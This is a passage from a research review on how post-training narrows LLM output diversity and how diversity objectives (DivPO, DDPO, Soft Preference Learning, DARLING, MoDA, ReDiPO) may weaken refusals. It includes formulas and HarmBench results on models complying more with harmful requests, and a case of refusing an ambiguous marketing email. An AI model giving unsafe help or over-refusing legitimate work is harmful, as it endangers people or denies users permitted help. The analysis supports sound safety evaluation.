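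Rewording a dual-use prompt often changed whether the answer was safe. All five versions drew safe answers in 53.2% of sets, all five drew unsafe answers in 21.4%, and the remaining 25.4% drew a mixture. Some of this variation is probably random, since most of the models ran at their default temperature and Larsen's repeated runs showed that labels can change without any rewording.

Uppaal and colleagues then investigated why models gave unsafe answers to dual-use prompts. They showed each model the prompt again without its earlier answer and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models usually chose the unrestricted answer, so they had failed to recognise the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail in its earlier answer.

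## Why training narrows outputs, and objectives that widen them

The post-training objective affects how many different answers a model gives, as well as which answers it favours. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random persona 10,000 times. The answers contained only about 255 different first names, 74 cities and 38 occupations. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse".

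Developers sometimes want narrow outputs. For example, they want a model to refuse a harmful request every time. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an objective that restores variety in stories could also bring back answers that safety training had made rare.

### How researchers measure diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in content. Researchers usually measure it by sampling several answers and comparing them. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, sorts the answers (usually ten per prompt) into classes of answers that serve the same purpose for a user, then counts the classes. A score of 1 means that all the answers fell into one class, even if their wording differed.

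Embedding distance avoids the sorting. A separate network turns each answer i into a vector e_i that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance over all pairs of the k answers:

$$\text{distance}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

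$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

It is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and log n if the model chooses equally among n answers.

These measures can disagree. A model that always refuses, but picks among 100 equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 4.6 and only one class of answer. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that embedding distance rose steadily with temperature while quality fell, whereas a language-model judge often rated low-quality answers as less diverse. The usual measures also miss some sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training meant to preserve diversity.

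### Why training narrows outputs

Training narrows outputs partly because of the preference data. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a typicality bias, in which annotators systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are matched on correctness. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will therefore still score conventional answers higher, and collecting more of the same data doesn't correct the bias.

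The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model makes this narrowing worse. Suppose the reward r includes a bonus of ε·log π_ref(y) for typical answers. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), so the bonus raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + ε/β. If ε equals β, two equally good answers that start at 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31%. If ε is five times β, they end at 92% and 8%.

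Maximising reward would narrow outputs even without this bias. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that if several answers tie for the highest reward, a model can put all its probability on one of them and still be optimal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself.

Training on expected reward can increase a model's preference for the more common of two equally correct answers. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for each of three answers. Two are correct, with probabilities of 60% and 20%, and earn a reward of 1. The third is wrong and earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. One gradient step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. With a step size of 1, the common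 correct answer's score rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the rare one's rises by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

A penalty for diverging from the reference model prevents total collapse, but at the usual strengths it still leaves a very lopsided distribution. Slocum and colleagues consider a population split between two preferred answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times its share of support raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, the reference model treats the two equally and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the first answer are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. With the same β and reference model, a 55–45 split in preferences becomes an 88–12 split in outputs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme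 form "preference collapse" and shows that it can occur even when the reward fully represents people's preferences.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is a cause of lost diversity. Slocum and colleagues say it is, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* says the pressure comes from the reward and the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the second view, since a larger β weakens the reward's effect. But developers can't raise β to increase variety without also tying the model more closely to its reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty rules out collapse because every answer keeps some probability. In the 80–20 example, however, the minority's answer keeps about 0.0001%, so almost no user would see it.

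In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested the effect of training pressure directly by training models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, on questions with two reasonable answers. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, including those about areas of life left out of training. DPO and reinforcement learning also pushed the models towards one side. More training made the models harder to steer back with explicit instructions, as did a weaker penalty in the DPO and reinforcement learning runs. The training signals were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary post-training pushes models towards one side.

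### Where diversity collapses in an open pipeline

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traces the loss of diversity through 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction-following, creative writing and contested values. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

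| Olmo 3 7B version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its diversity during SFT, on 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. The Instruct version in the table starts from that SFT checkpoint, which had kept 38% of the base model's diversity, rather than from the base model itself. Its own SFT, on data from more varied sources, raised the figure to 62%. This fits the conclusion of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and dataset.

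DPO then reduced diversity by 23 points in the Instruct version and 4 in the reasoning version. The two DPO runs used the same pool of prompts but different preference pairs, and the reasoning model already had little diversity before DPO. The study therefore can't separate the effect of DPO from that of its data or starting model.

Diversity rose slightly during the reasoning model's reinforcement learning run, even though the run did not penalise divergence from the reference model and maximising reward could in principle have collapsed diversity completely. In the Instruct version, the same stage reduced diversity on GSM8K by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity, as probability moved to the dominant correct method.

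The reasoning model's answers lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On creative-writing prompts, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off the model's written reasoning didn't restore the lost variety.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. The researchers repeated the measurement on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. On IFEval, 83% of the fall remained, so most of the narrowing was among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 38% remained. A developer who restored all of a base model's variety would also restore many of its errors.

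### Changing the pairs or their weights

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but it has limits. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts on which every option should have been equally likely, and the models chose the same option more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the log-probability gap between options exceeded 14, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. Developers have therefore tried to change the training.

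Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), the method that Lanchantin and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO loss and changes how developers choose the pairs:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the score range form a high-reward pool, and answers near the bottom form a low-reward pool. A threshold sets how much of the range each pool covers.
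3. The most diverse answer in the high-reward pool becomes the preferred answer, and the least diverse in the low-reward pool becomes the rejected one.

Developers can define diversity as a low probability under the model, the use of uncommon words, or the verdict of a language-model judge. Suppose the model writes these five answers, with a threshold of 25% and low probability as the measure:

| Answer | Reward | Model's probability | Pool |
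|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30% | High |
| B | 0.9 | 5% | High |
| C | 0.5 | 10% | Neither |
| D | 0.2 | 25% | Low |
| E | 0.0 | 2% | Low |

The usual rule, which pairs the best answer with the worst, would train the model to prefer A to E, making an already common answer more likely. DivPO trains the model to prefer B to D, which makes a rare good answer more likely and a common bad one less likely.

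On the persona task, Lanchantin and colleagues measured the number of distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of all valid answers. The share averaged 24% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before further training. Training on freshly sampled answers lowered it to 9% with DPO and raised it to 54% with DivPO. The task was an easy setting for DivPO because training and testing used the same single prompt.

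Diversified DPO (DDPO) keeps all the pairs and gives some of them more weight. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply each pair's loss by δ_w, the average distance between the preferred answer and the other answers to the same prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta_w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

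This is the ordinary DPO loss multiplied by the weight δ_w. At the same margin, a preferred answer with δ_w = 0.6 produces an update three times as strong as one with δ_w = 0.2. The weight never reverses a preference. The method needs at least three answers per prompt because, with only two, each is equally far from the other.

Chung and colleagues trained models on stories that Reddit users had written in response to shared prompts, and used upvotes to measure quality. Their best 8-billion-parameter model was about as diverse as the human stories, and its quality was close to GPT-4o's. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but a small change to the loss or higher-quality stories fixed this. They also made a version of ORPO that applies the same weight to both terms of its loss.

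### Separating entropy from the penalty

Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, changes the optimum that training aims for. Its starting point is that the KL penalty combines two goals:

$$-\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy term favours variety, and the other term favours answers that the reference model finds likely. The ordinary objective multiplies both by β. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α:

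$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

$$r(y)-\alpha\log\pi(y)-\alpha+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for log π(y) gives

$$\log\pi(y)=\frac{r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\alpha}+\frac{\lambda-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

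The last fraction is the same for every answer, so it only rescales the probabilities. Taking exponentials leaves

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\;e^{\,r(y)/\alpha}$$

Entropy is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum when α is positive. Several intermediate lines in the appendix of Slocum and colleagues' paper have the wrong sign on the reference term, but its final formula is the same.

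When α = β, the result is the ordinary optimum. For other values, it is the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. When α is larger than β, the power is below 1, so the distribution is flatter. For example, if the ordinary optimum gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, making α twice β changes them to about 70%, 22% and 7%. The order stays the same, but the rarest answer gains the most in relative terms, regardless of why it was rare.

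The table applies the formula to the earlier example of divided opinion, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that assigns both answers equal probability.

| α | Majority answer, 80–20 split | Majority answer, 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary objective) | 99.9999% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 55% |

At α = 1, the model's answers match the population's preferences. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best in practice, partly because some disagreement in preference data is noise that a model shouldn't copy.

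Developers can train towards this optimum without reinforcement learning, using a loss much like DPO's:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The margin starts at (α − β) times the log-ratio of the two answers' reference probabilities, whereas in DPO it starts at zero. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a preferred answer that the reference model finds e²⁰ times less likely than the rejected one starts with a margin of −2. If the preferred answer is instead e²⁰ times more likely, the margin starts at +2 and the first update is about seven times weaker. The loss therefore gives more weight to preferred answers that the reference model rarely gives. DDPO does something similar, but it measures rarity by comparing the answers themselves.

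The ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. In Slocum and colleagues' story example, DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced many strings that weren't words, while Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 added variety with much less damage. DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but on the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO.

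*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proposes a training objective that maximises only entropy, subject to a constraint on quality.

### Adding diversity to the reward

Reinforcement learning already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so the reward can depend on how different those answers are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their version DARLING. A classifier decides which answers mean the same thing, and the reward for answer i in a group of n is

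$$r_i=\text{quality}_i\times\text{Norm}\left(\frac{\text{number of answers that differ from answer } i}{n-1}\right)$$

where Norm scales the diversity score to between 0 and 1. Suppose a model writes four jokes of equal quality, 0.9, and two of them use the same pun. Each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3 and its reward is 0.6. The other two jokes each get 0.9 (assuming that Norm leaves these values unchanged). With a quality reward alone, GRPO would learn nothing from four equal scores. DARLING makes the repeated joke less likely and the other two more likely.

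Because the reward multiplies quality by variety, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem earns zero, however unusual it is. When quality is scored on a scale, more variety can make up for lower quality. For example, an original joke of quality 0.6 would earn as much as the repeated joke of quality 0.9.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's.

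| Training | NoveltyBench classes | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

For this model, DARLING mostly prevented a loss of diversity that GRPO would have caused. On Llama 3.3 70B, which started with less variety, it raised the score from 2.95 to 4.26. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, also reward quality and diversity together, but measure diversity with determinantal point processes, which favour sets of dissimilar answers.

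MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), makes diversity something the user can switch on. In training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to find its own ways to make them differ. The reward is

$$r_i=\lambda_q\,q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,d_i+\text{penalties},\qquad d_i=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

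Here q_i is a quality reward, d_i is the distance from answer i to the most similar other answer, and the λs are weights. The penalties discourage excess length, switching language and faulty formatting. The quality gate g_i is 1 if the answer's score from a reward model reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer earns nothing for being unusual. Five answers from the original model set the threshold for each prompt:

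$$\text{threshold}=s_{\min}+\kappa\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where s_min, s_max and s̄ are their lowest, highest and average scores, and κ is a setting. If those scores are 2, 7 and 5 and κ is 0.5, the threshold is 3. The gate can therefore admit answers well below the original model's average, and it checks only what the reward model measures.

MoDA is stricter about repetition than DARLING because it scores an answer's diversity by its distance from the nearest other answer. If one answer in a group of six has an exact copy and differs from the other four, DARLING gives it a diversity score of 4/5, while MoDA gives it zero.

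On open-ended questions similar to some of its training data, MoDA raised Qwen3 8B's embedding distance, a measure of diversity, from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. When the task was to propose new research ideas, embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and both DivPO and DARLING did better. A version trained on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but its accuracy fell sharply when it used the roles. Without the role instruction, the model returns to its standard behavior.

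### Recovering answers from the base model

DivPO and the reinforcement learning methods choose among answers that the instruct model writes, so they can rarely reinforce an answer that earlier training has nearly eliminated. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked a Qwen3 4B model ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground, and it described a translucent child spirit every time.

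Their method, ReDiPO, takes the missing answers from the base model. For each prompt, the base and instruct models each write 16 answers, and the instruct model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. A judge removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score well below the instruct model's average. The remaining answers each get a marginal diversity score:

$$D(r_i)=1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

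ReDiPO then pairs answers whose quality scores differ by no more than a set tolerance and marks the one with the higher D as preferred. It keeps the quarter of the pairs with the largest gaps in diversity, limits how often any answer can appear, and trains the instruct model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. Matching the quality scores means the preference mostly reflects diversity. The rewriting is also meant to keep the model from learning to prefer the base model's style. In a small check, people found that the rewriting at least partly preserved the topic in 70% to 93% of cases, depending on the model.

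Samuel and colleagues trained on 5,535 brainstorming, creative-writing and open-ended factual prompts. These are the numbers of distinct answers on NoveltyBench:

| Model | Base | Instruct | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO recovered more than half of the lost variety on all three models. Choosing pairs at random from the same filtered answers gave Olmo a score of only 5.76, so most of the gain comes from the selection rule. In a separate comparison on Qwen3 4B with creative-writing prompts, DDPO scored 6.83 and ReDiPO scored 5.88, but DDPO did much worse on tests of general quality.

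DivPO's results vary between studies. It added almost nothing here and lowered Llama's score in Li and colleagues' experiment, yet more than doubled variety on its own persona task and did well in the MoDA comparison. The persona task rewarded variety on the exact prompt used in training, while NoveltyBench uses new prompts. The MoDA comparison used a different model and different training data, and measured diversity by embedding distance instead of classes of answer. A gain on one diversity test is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another.

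### Which of these studies tested safety

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* is the only paper among those introducing these methods that reports a safety benchmark. Samuel and colleagues ran ReDiPO, DPO, DivPO and DDPO on direct requests from HarmBench. ReDiPO is also the only method of the six that explicitly filters unsafe answers out of its training pairs.

The other papers measured the qualities their methods were meant to improve. Lanchantin and colleagues tested personas and stories, Chung and colleagues tested creative writing, and Li and colleagues tested instruction-following, creative writing and competition mathematics. Slocum and colleagues trained some of their models on preferences about helpful and harmless answers, but evaluated chat quality, mathematics and calibration, not refusals. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists more varied unsafe outputs among the risks of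 MoDA, but MoDA's 11 evaluation tasks include no harmful requests.

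## What diversity objectives do to refusals

A model that refuses a harmful request every time puts almost all its probability on refusals. An objective that spreads probability more widely could move some of it to compliance. Most of the public evidence on whether this happens comes from the paper on ReDiPO, a method that trains an instruct model on varied answers recovered from its base model.

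### How spreading probability could weaken refusals

Soft Preference Learning shows the risk most clearly because its optimum has a formula. The method from Slocum and colleagues gives entropy its own weight, α, which has the effect of raising every probability in the ordinary optimum to the power β/α and then rescaling. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and the reward scores refusal and compliance equally. The ordinary objective leaves the refusal rate at 95%. With β/α = 0.5, it becomes

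$$\frac{\sqrt{0.95}}{\sqrt{0.95}+\sqrt{0.05}}=\frac{0.975}{0.975+0.224}=0.81$$

Compliance rises from 5% to 19%, so a user who asks ten times has an 87% chance of getting help at least once, up from 40%.

This calculation treats refusal and compliance as one answer each. Real models can word both in many ways, and the formula flattens the probabilities of individual answers. If a model has n_r equally likely refusals and n_c equally likely compliant answers, and refuses with probability p, the new odds of refusal are

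$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{n_r}{n_c}\right)^{1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The table applies this to a model that starts with a 95% refusal rate.

| Compliant answers per refusal wording | Refusal rate, α = 1.25β | Refusal rate, α = 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 93% |
| 1 | 91% | 81% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% |
| 100 | 81% | 30% |

A model with a few stock refusals and many ways to comply is therefore much more exposed than the simple calculation suggests. More varied refusals would partly protect it.

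A reward that favours refusal also helps, but flattening still increases the risk. Suppose refusal earns 0.5 more than compliance, β is 0.1 and each has a single wording. At the ordinary optimum, the model complies about 0.04% of the time. Doubling α raises that roughly 50-fold, to 1.8%, although the model still refuses over 98% of the time.

Setting α = 1 makes the outputs match the population's preferences if the reference model is neutral, which makes sense for a question about economic policy. But if 95% of annotators prefer a refusal to bomb-making instructions, the same model would provide the instructions 5% of the time. The ordinary objective exaggerates majority preferences, which is useful on harmful requests. Annotators also make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate among raters in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they trained on, and say that much of it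 is probably noise.

### Restricting where the variety goes

Developers can reward variety only among safe answers. A model could then learn many ways to decline a request, or to offer a harmless alternative, without any incentive to comply. This works only if the filter or reward detects harm. DARLING, for instance, gives an unusual harmful answer no reward if its quality score is zero, but could reward the same answer highly if the score measures only usefulness.

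The other option is to train for variety only on harmless prompts, such as requests for stories. This training could then change refusals only through the weights the model uses for all prompts.

ReDiPO does both: it filters out unsafe answers, and its prompts are harmless ones from Dolly-15k, a public instruction dataset.

### ReDiPO's results on HarmBench

Samuel and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench requests without jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with 95% intervals. The researchers trained each version only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

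| Model | Base | Instruct | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 41.3% ± 6.3 | 4.2% ± 2.5 | 6.3% ± 2.9 | 5.0% ± 2.7 | 2.9% ± 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 55.4% ± 6.7 | 10.4% ± 3.7 | 9.2% ± 3.5 | 9.2% ± 3.8 | 8.3% ± 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% ± 6.0 | 22.5% ± 5.2 | 36.7% ± 6.1 | 25.0% ± 5.4 | 19.2% ± 5.0 |

ReDiPO has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench for all three models, even though it draws on base models that answer about half of the benchmark's requests harmfully. But its reductions are small. All the HarmBench scores in the study are consistent with a test of 240 prompts. If that was the test size, harmful answers fell from 10 to 7 on Qwen, from 25 to 20 on Olmo and from 54 to 46 on Llama.

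Samuel and colleagues also count the prompts on which each trained model's answer changed from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. The ReDiPO counts match those totals exactly:

| Model | Became unsafe with ReDiPO | Became safe with ReDiPO | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4 | 9 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 15 | 13% |

The last column is the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely. None of the three reductions is distinguishable from noise. Pooling the models gives 28 improvements and 12 failures. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 60 tries, but this overstates the evidence because all three models answered the same prompts.

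A search over ReDiPO's settings gives another reason for doubt. Samuel and colleagues trained Olmo with nine combinations of two settings, which control how closely the answers in a pair must match in quality and what share of the pairs to keep. The attack success rate ranged from 8.3% to 11.3% and averaged 10.1%, almost the same as the instruct model's 10.4%. The main results use the combination that happened to have the lowest rate.

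The results are better evidence that ReDiPO did little harm. On each model, the counts of changed answers make an increase of more than about one percentage point unlikely, at least for this kind of test. Llama's answers to the HarmBench prompts averaged 60 words before training, 59 after ReDiPO and 123 after DPO, which also suggests that it kept refusing after ReDiPO.

These attack success rates are hard to compare with those from other studies. *OPIUM* (2026), for example, used 320 direct HarmBench requests. Samuel and colleagues also capped answers at 256 tokens, half of HarmBench's standard limit.

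### Where harmful answers increased

DPO clearly made Llama less safe. Its ASR rose from 22.5% to 36.7%, and the intervals don't overlap. On 40 prompts a safe answer became unsafe, while only four changed the other way. (Those counts imply 36 more harmful answers and the scores imply 34, but this discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.)

The DPO run had no diversity objective. It used only harmless prompts and trained Llama to prefer answers that a reward model scored higher for following instructions. Llama then refused less often, and its answers became less varied. A model can therefore lose variety without refusing more, and can refuse less even when trained only on harmless prompts. Likelihood displacement may have contributed, but the study doesn't report the probabilities needed to check.

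DivPO had no measurable effect on any model's attack success rate. It also added almost no diversity in these runs, so we can't tell from them how refusals would change if DivPO did make a model more varied. On Llama, the total number of unsafe answers barely changed, but 23 individual answers became unsafe and 17 became safe.

DDPO, which gives more weight to pairs whose preferred answer is unusual, increased ASR the most. After training on creative-writing prompts, Qwen3 4B had an ASR of 29.6% ± 5.8 with DDPO and 7.5% ± 3.1 with ReDiPO, compared with 4.2% ± 2.5 for the original instruct model. These rates correspond to 71, 18 and 10 harmful answers on 240 prompts.

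DDPO's rise is far too large to be noise, but its cause is uncertain. The DDPO run trained on human-written stories, while ReDiPO trained on answers that the instruct model had written or rewritten. DDPO also damaged instruction-following, lowering IFEval accuracy to 57%, compared with 82% for both ReDiPO and the original model. The model may have lost refusals along with other assistant habits because the stories were so unlike its usual answers. Training with ordinary DPO on the same stories would show how much of the damage comes from DDPO's extra weight on unusual ones, but the study didn't include that run.

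ReDiPO did slightly worse than the instruct model in this comparison, with eight more harmful answers. Chance could explain both this difference and the reductions in the main experiment.

### Separating the filter from the diversity signal

ReDiPO combines several steps, so Samuel and colleagues removed or replaced some of them one at a time on Olmo. The last column gives each ASR as a count out of 240.

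| Version | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | ASR | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 5.57 | 10.4% | 25 |
| Random pairs from the filtered answers | 5.76 | 10.4% | 25 |
| Without rewriting | 6.64 | 10.0% | 24 |
| Without matching quality within pairs | 7.18 | 9.6% | 23 |
| Without the quality filter | 7.21 | 9.2% | 22 |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 | 8.3% | 20 |

The comparison with random pairs is the most useful for judging the diversity signal. Both versions use answers that passed the safety filter, but only full ReDiPO systematically prefers the more unusual answer, and that preference did not increase harmful answers. Safety also rises toward the bottom of the table, the opposite of what we would expect if variety itself weakened refusals. But the versions differ by at most five prompts, which is too few to show that variety improves safety or to support the paper's conclusion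 that the quality filter and quality matching help protect safety.

None of these versions removes the safety filter, so the experiment doesn't test whether ReDiPO needs it. The safety filter removed only 1.0% to 2.0% of the generated answers, depending on the model, whereas the quality filter removed about half. Because so few answers were unsafe, the choice of harmless prompts may have mattered more than the safety filter. But a method that selects unusual answers might pick unsafe ones disproportionately often, so removing even 1% could matter.

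As a further safeguard, Samuel and colleagues excluded checkpoints whose share of safe answers was more than 15 percentage points below the instruct model's. From the remaining checkpoints in each training run, they chose the one with the most varied answers on 100 validation prompts. The limit was loose, and the validation prompts were harmless, like the training prompts.

### What the HarmBench test could not detect

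The most important missing test is repeated sampling on HarmBench. Samuel and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 for NoveltyBench, but for HarmBench they took one answer and always chose the most likely next token. A model whose refusal rate had fallen from 95% to 81% would usually still refuse under the HarmBench procedure, because refusal would remain its most likely response. The procedure detects changes in the most likely response, but a diversity objective would probably affect less likely responses first.

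A better test would sample many answers at the temperature people use for creative work. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) samples 25 answers to each of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and looks for prompts that draw no harmful answer in the first five attempts but at least one in the next 20. Applying this design to an instruct model before and after ReDiPO would show whether the training had made these rare harmful answers more common.

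The reported scores also don't cover jailbreaks, which are attacks designed to get past the model's refusals. Samuel and colleagues describe their prompts as standard requests without extra context, but some of their published examples include background material, such as a computer's system information followed by a request for a way to break into it. A diversity objective might leave the model's answer to a plain request unchanged and still make the model easier to jailbreak.

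The remaining gap in ReDiPO's evaluation is that it doesn't check for over-refusal. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to select preference data for safety training, uses XSTest's safe prompts to check that a lower attack success rate doesn't come simply from refusing more of everything.

In one of ReDiPO's published examples, the prompt gives a profile of an IT worker and asks for an email persuading him to click on a link. The original Llama model wrote what reads like a marketing email, while the ReDiPO version declined in two short sentences. The request could be preparation for a phishing attack or ordinary advertising, but the refusal counts as an improvement on HarmBench in either case.

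### Asking for several answers at once

Users can also get more variety without further training. In Verbalized Sampling, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the user asks for several answers in one reply, along with the probability of each. On the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO, this kept about 67% of the base model's diversity in a poetry task, compared with 24% for ordinary prompting.

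Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling doesn't compromise safety. They tested it on more than 350 potentially risky prompts, according to The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't affect refusals of requests that don't use it, but its prompt format could change how the model treats a harmful request. Users can also directly request answers the model would rarely give, by asking for those below a chosen probability, so a thorough safety test would vary that threshold.

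Samuel and colleagues tried a simpler approach, using system prompts to ask for unusual or original answers. The prompts raised Qwen's NoveltyBench score from 2.56 to 3.75 but had almost no effect on Llama's. The researchers measured only diversity in that experiment.

### Refusals are already repetitive

The flattening formula suggests that a model is most exposed when it has few ways to refuse, and existing models do tend to reuse the same refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two instruct models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, while the most common opening for harmful ones appeared in more than 20%. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide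 information".

This measures repetition across prompts, while the formula concerns different answers to the same prompt. A model could begin every refusal with the same words and still vary the rest. But heavy use of a single opening suggests that the model has few distinct refusals.

Zhang and colleagues argue that stock refusals are also easy to lose. They trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence, and it learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. It had apparently learned to attach a string to a category of prompt without needing to understand what was wrong with each request. They propose Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), which replaces the stock refusals with responses that explain the particular harm and redirect the user.

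They tested NEST by running SFT on three base models with 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then training the models on another 10,000 harmless instructions. Each cell gives the share of AdvBench prompts that got a harmful answer before and after the additional training, averaged over three runs.

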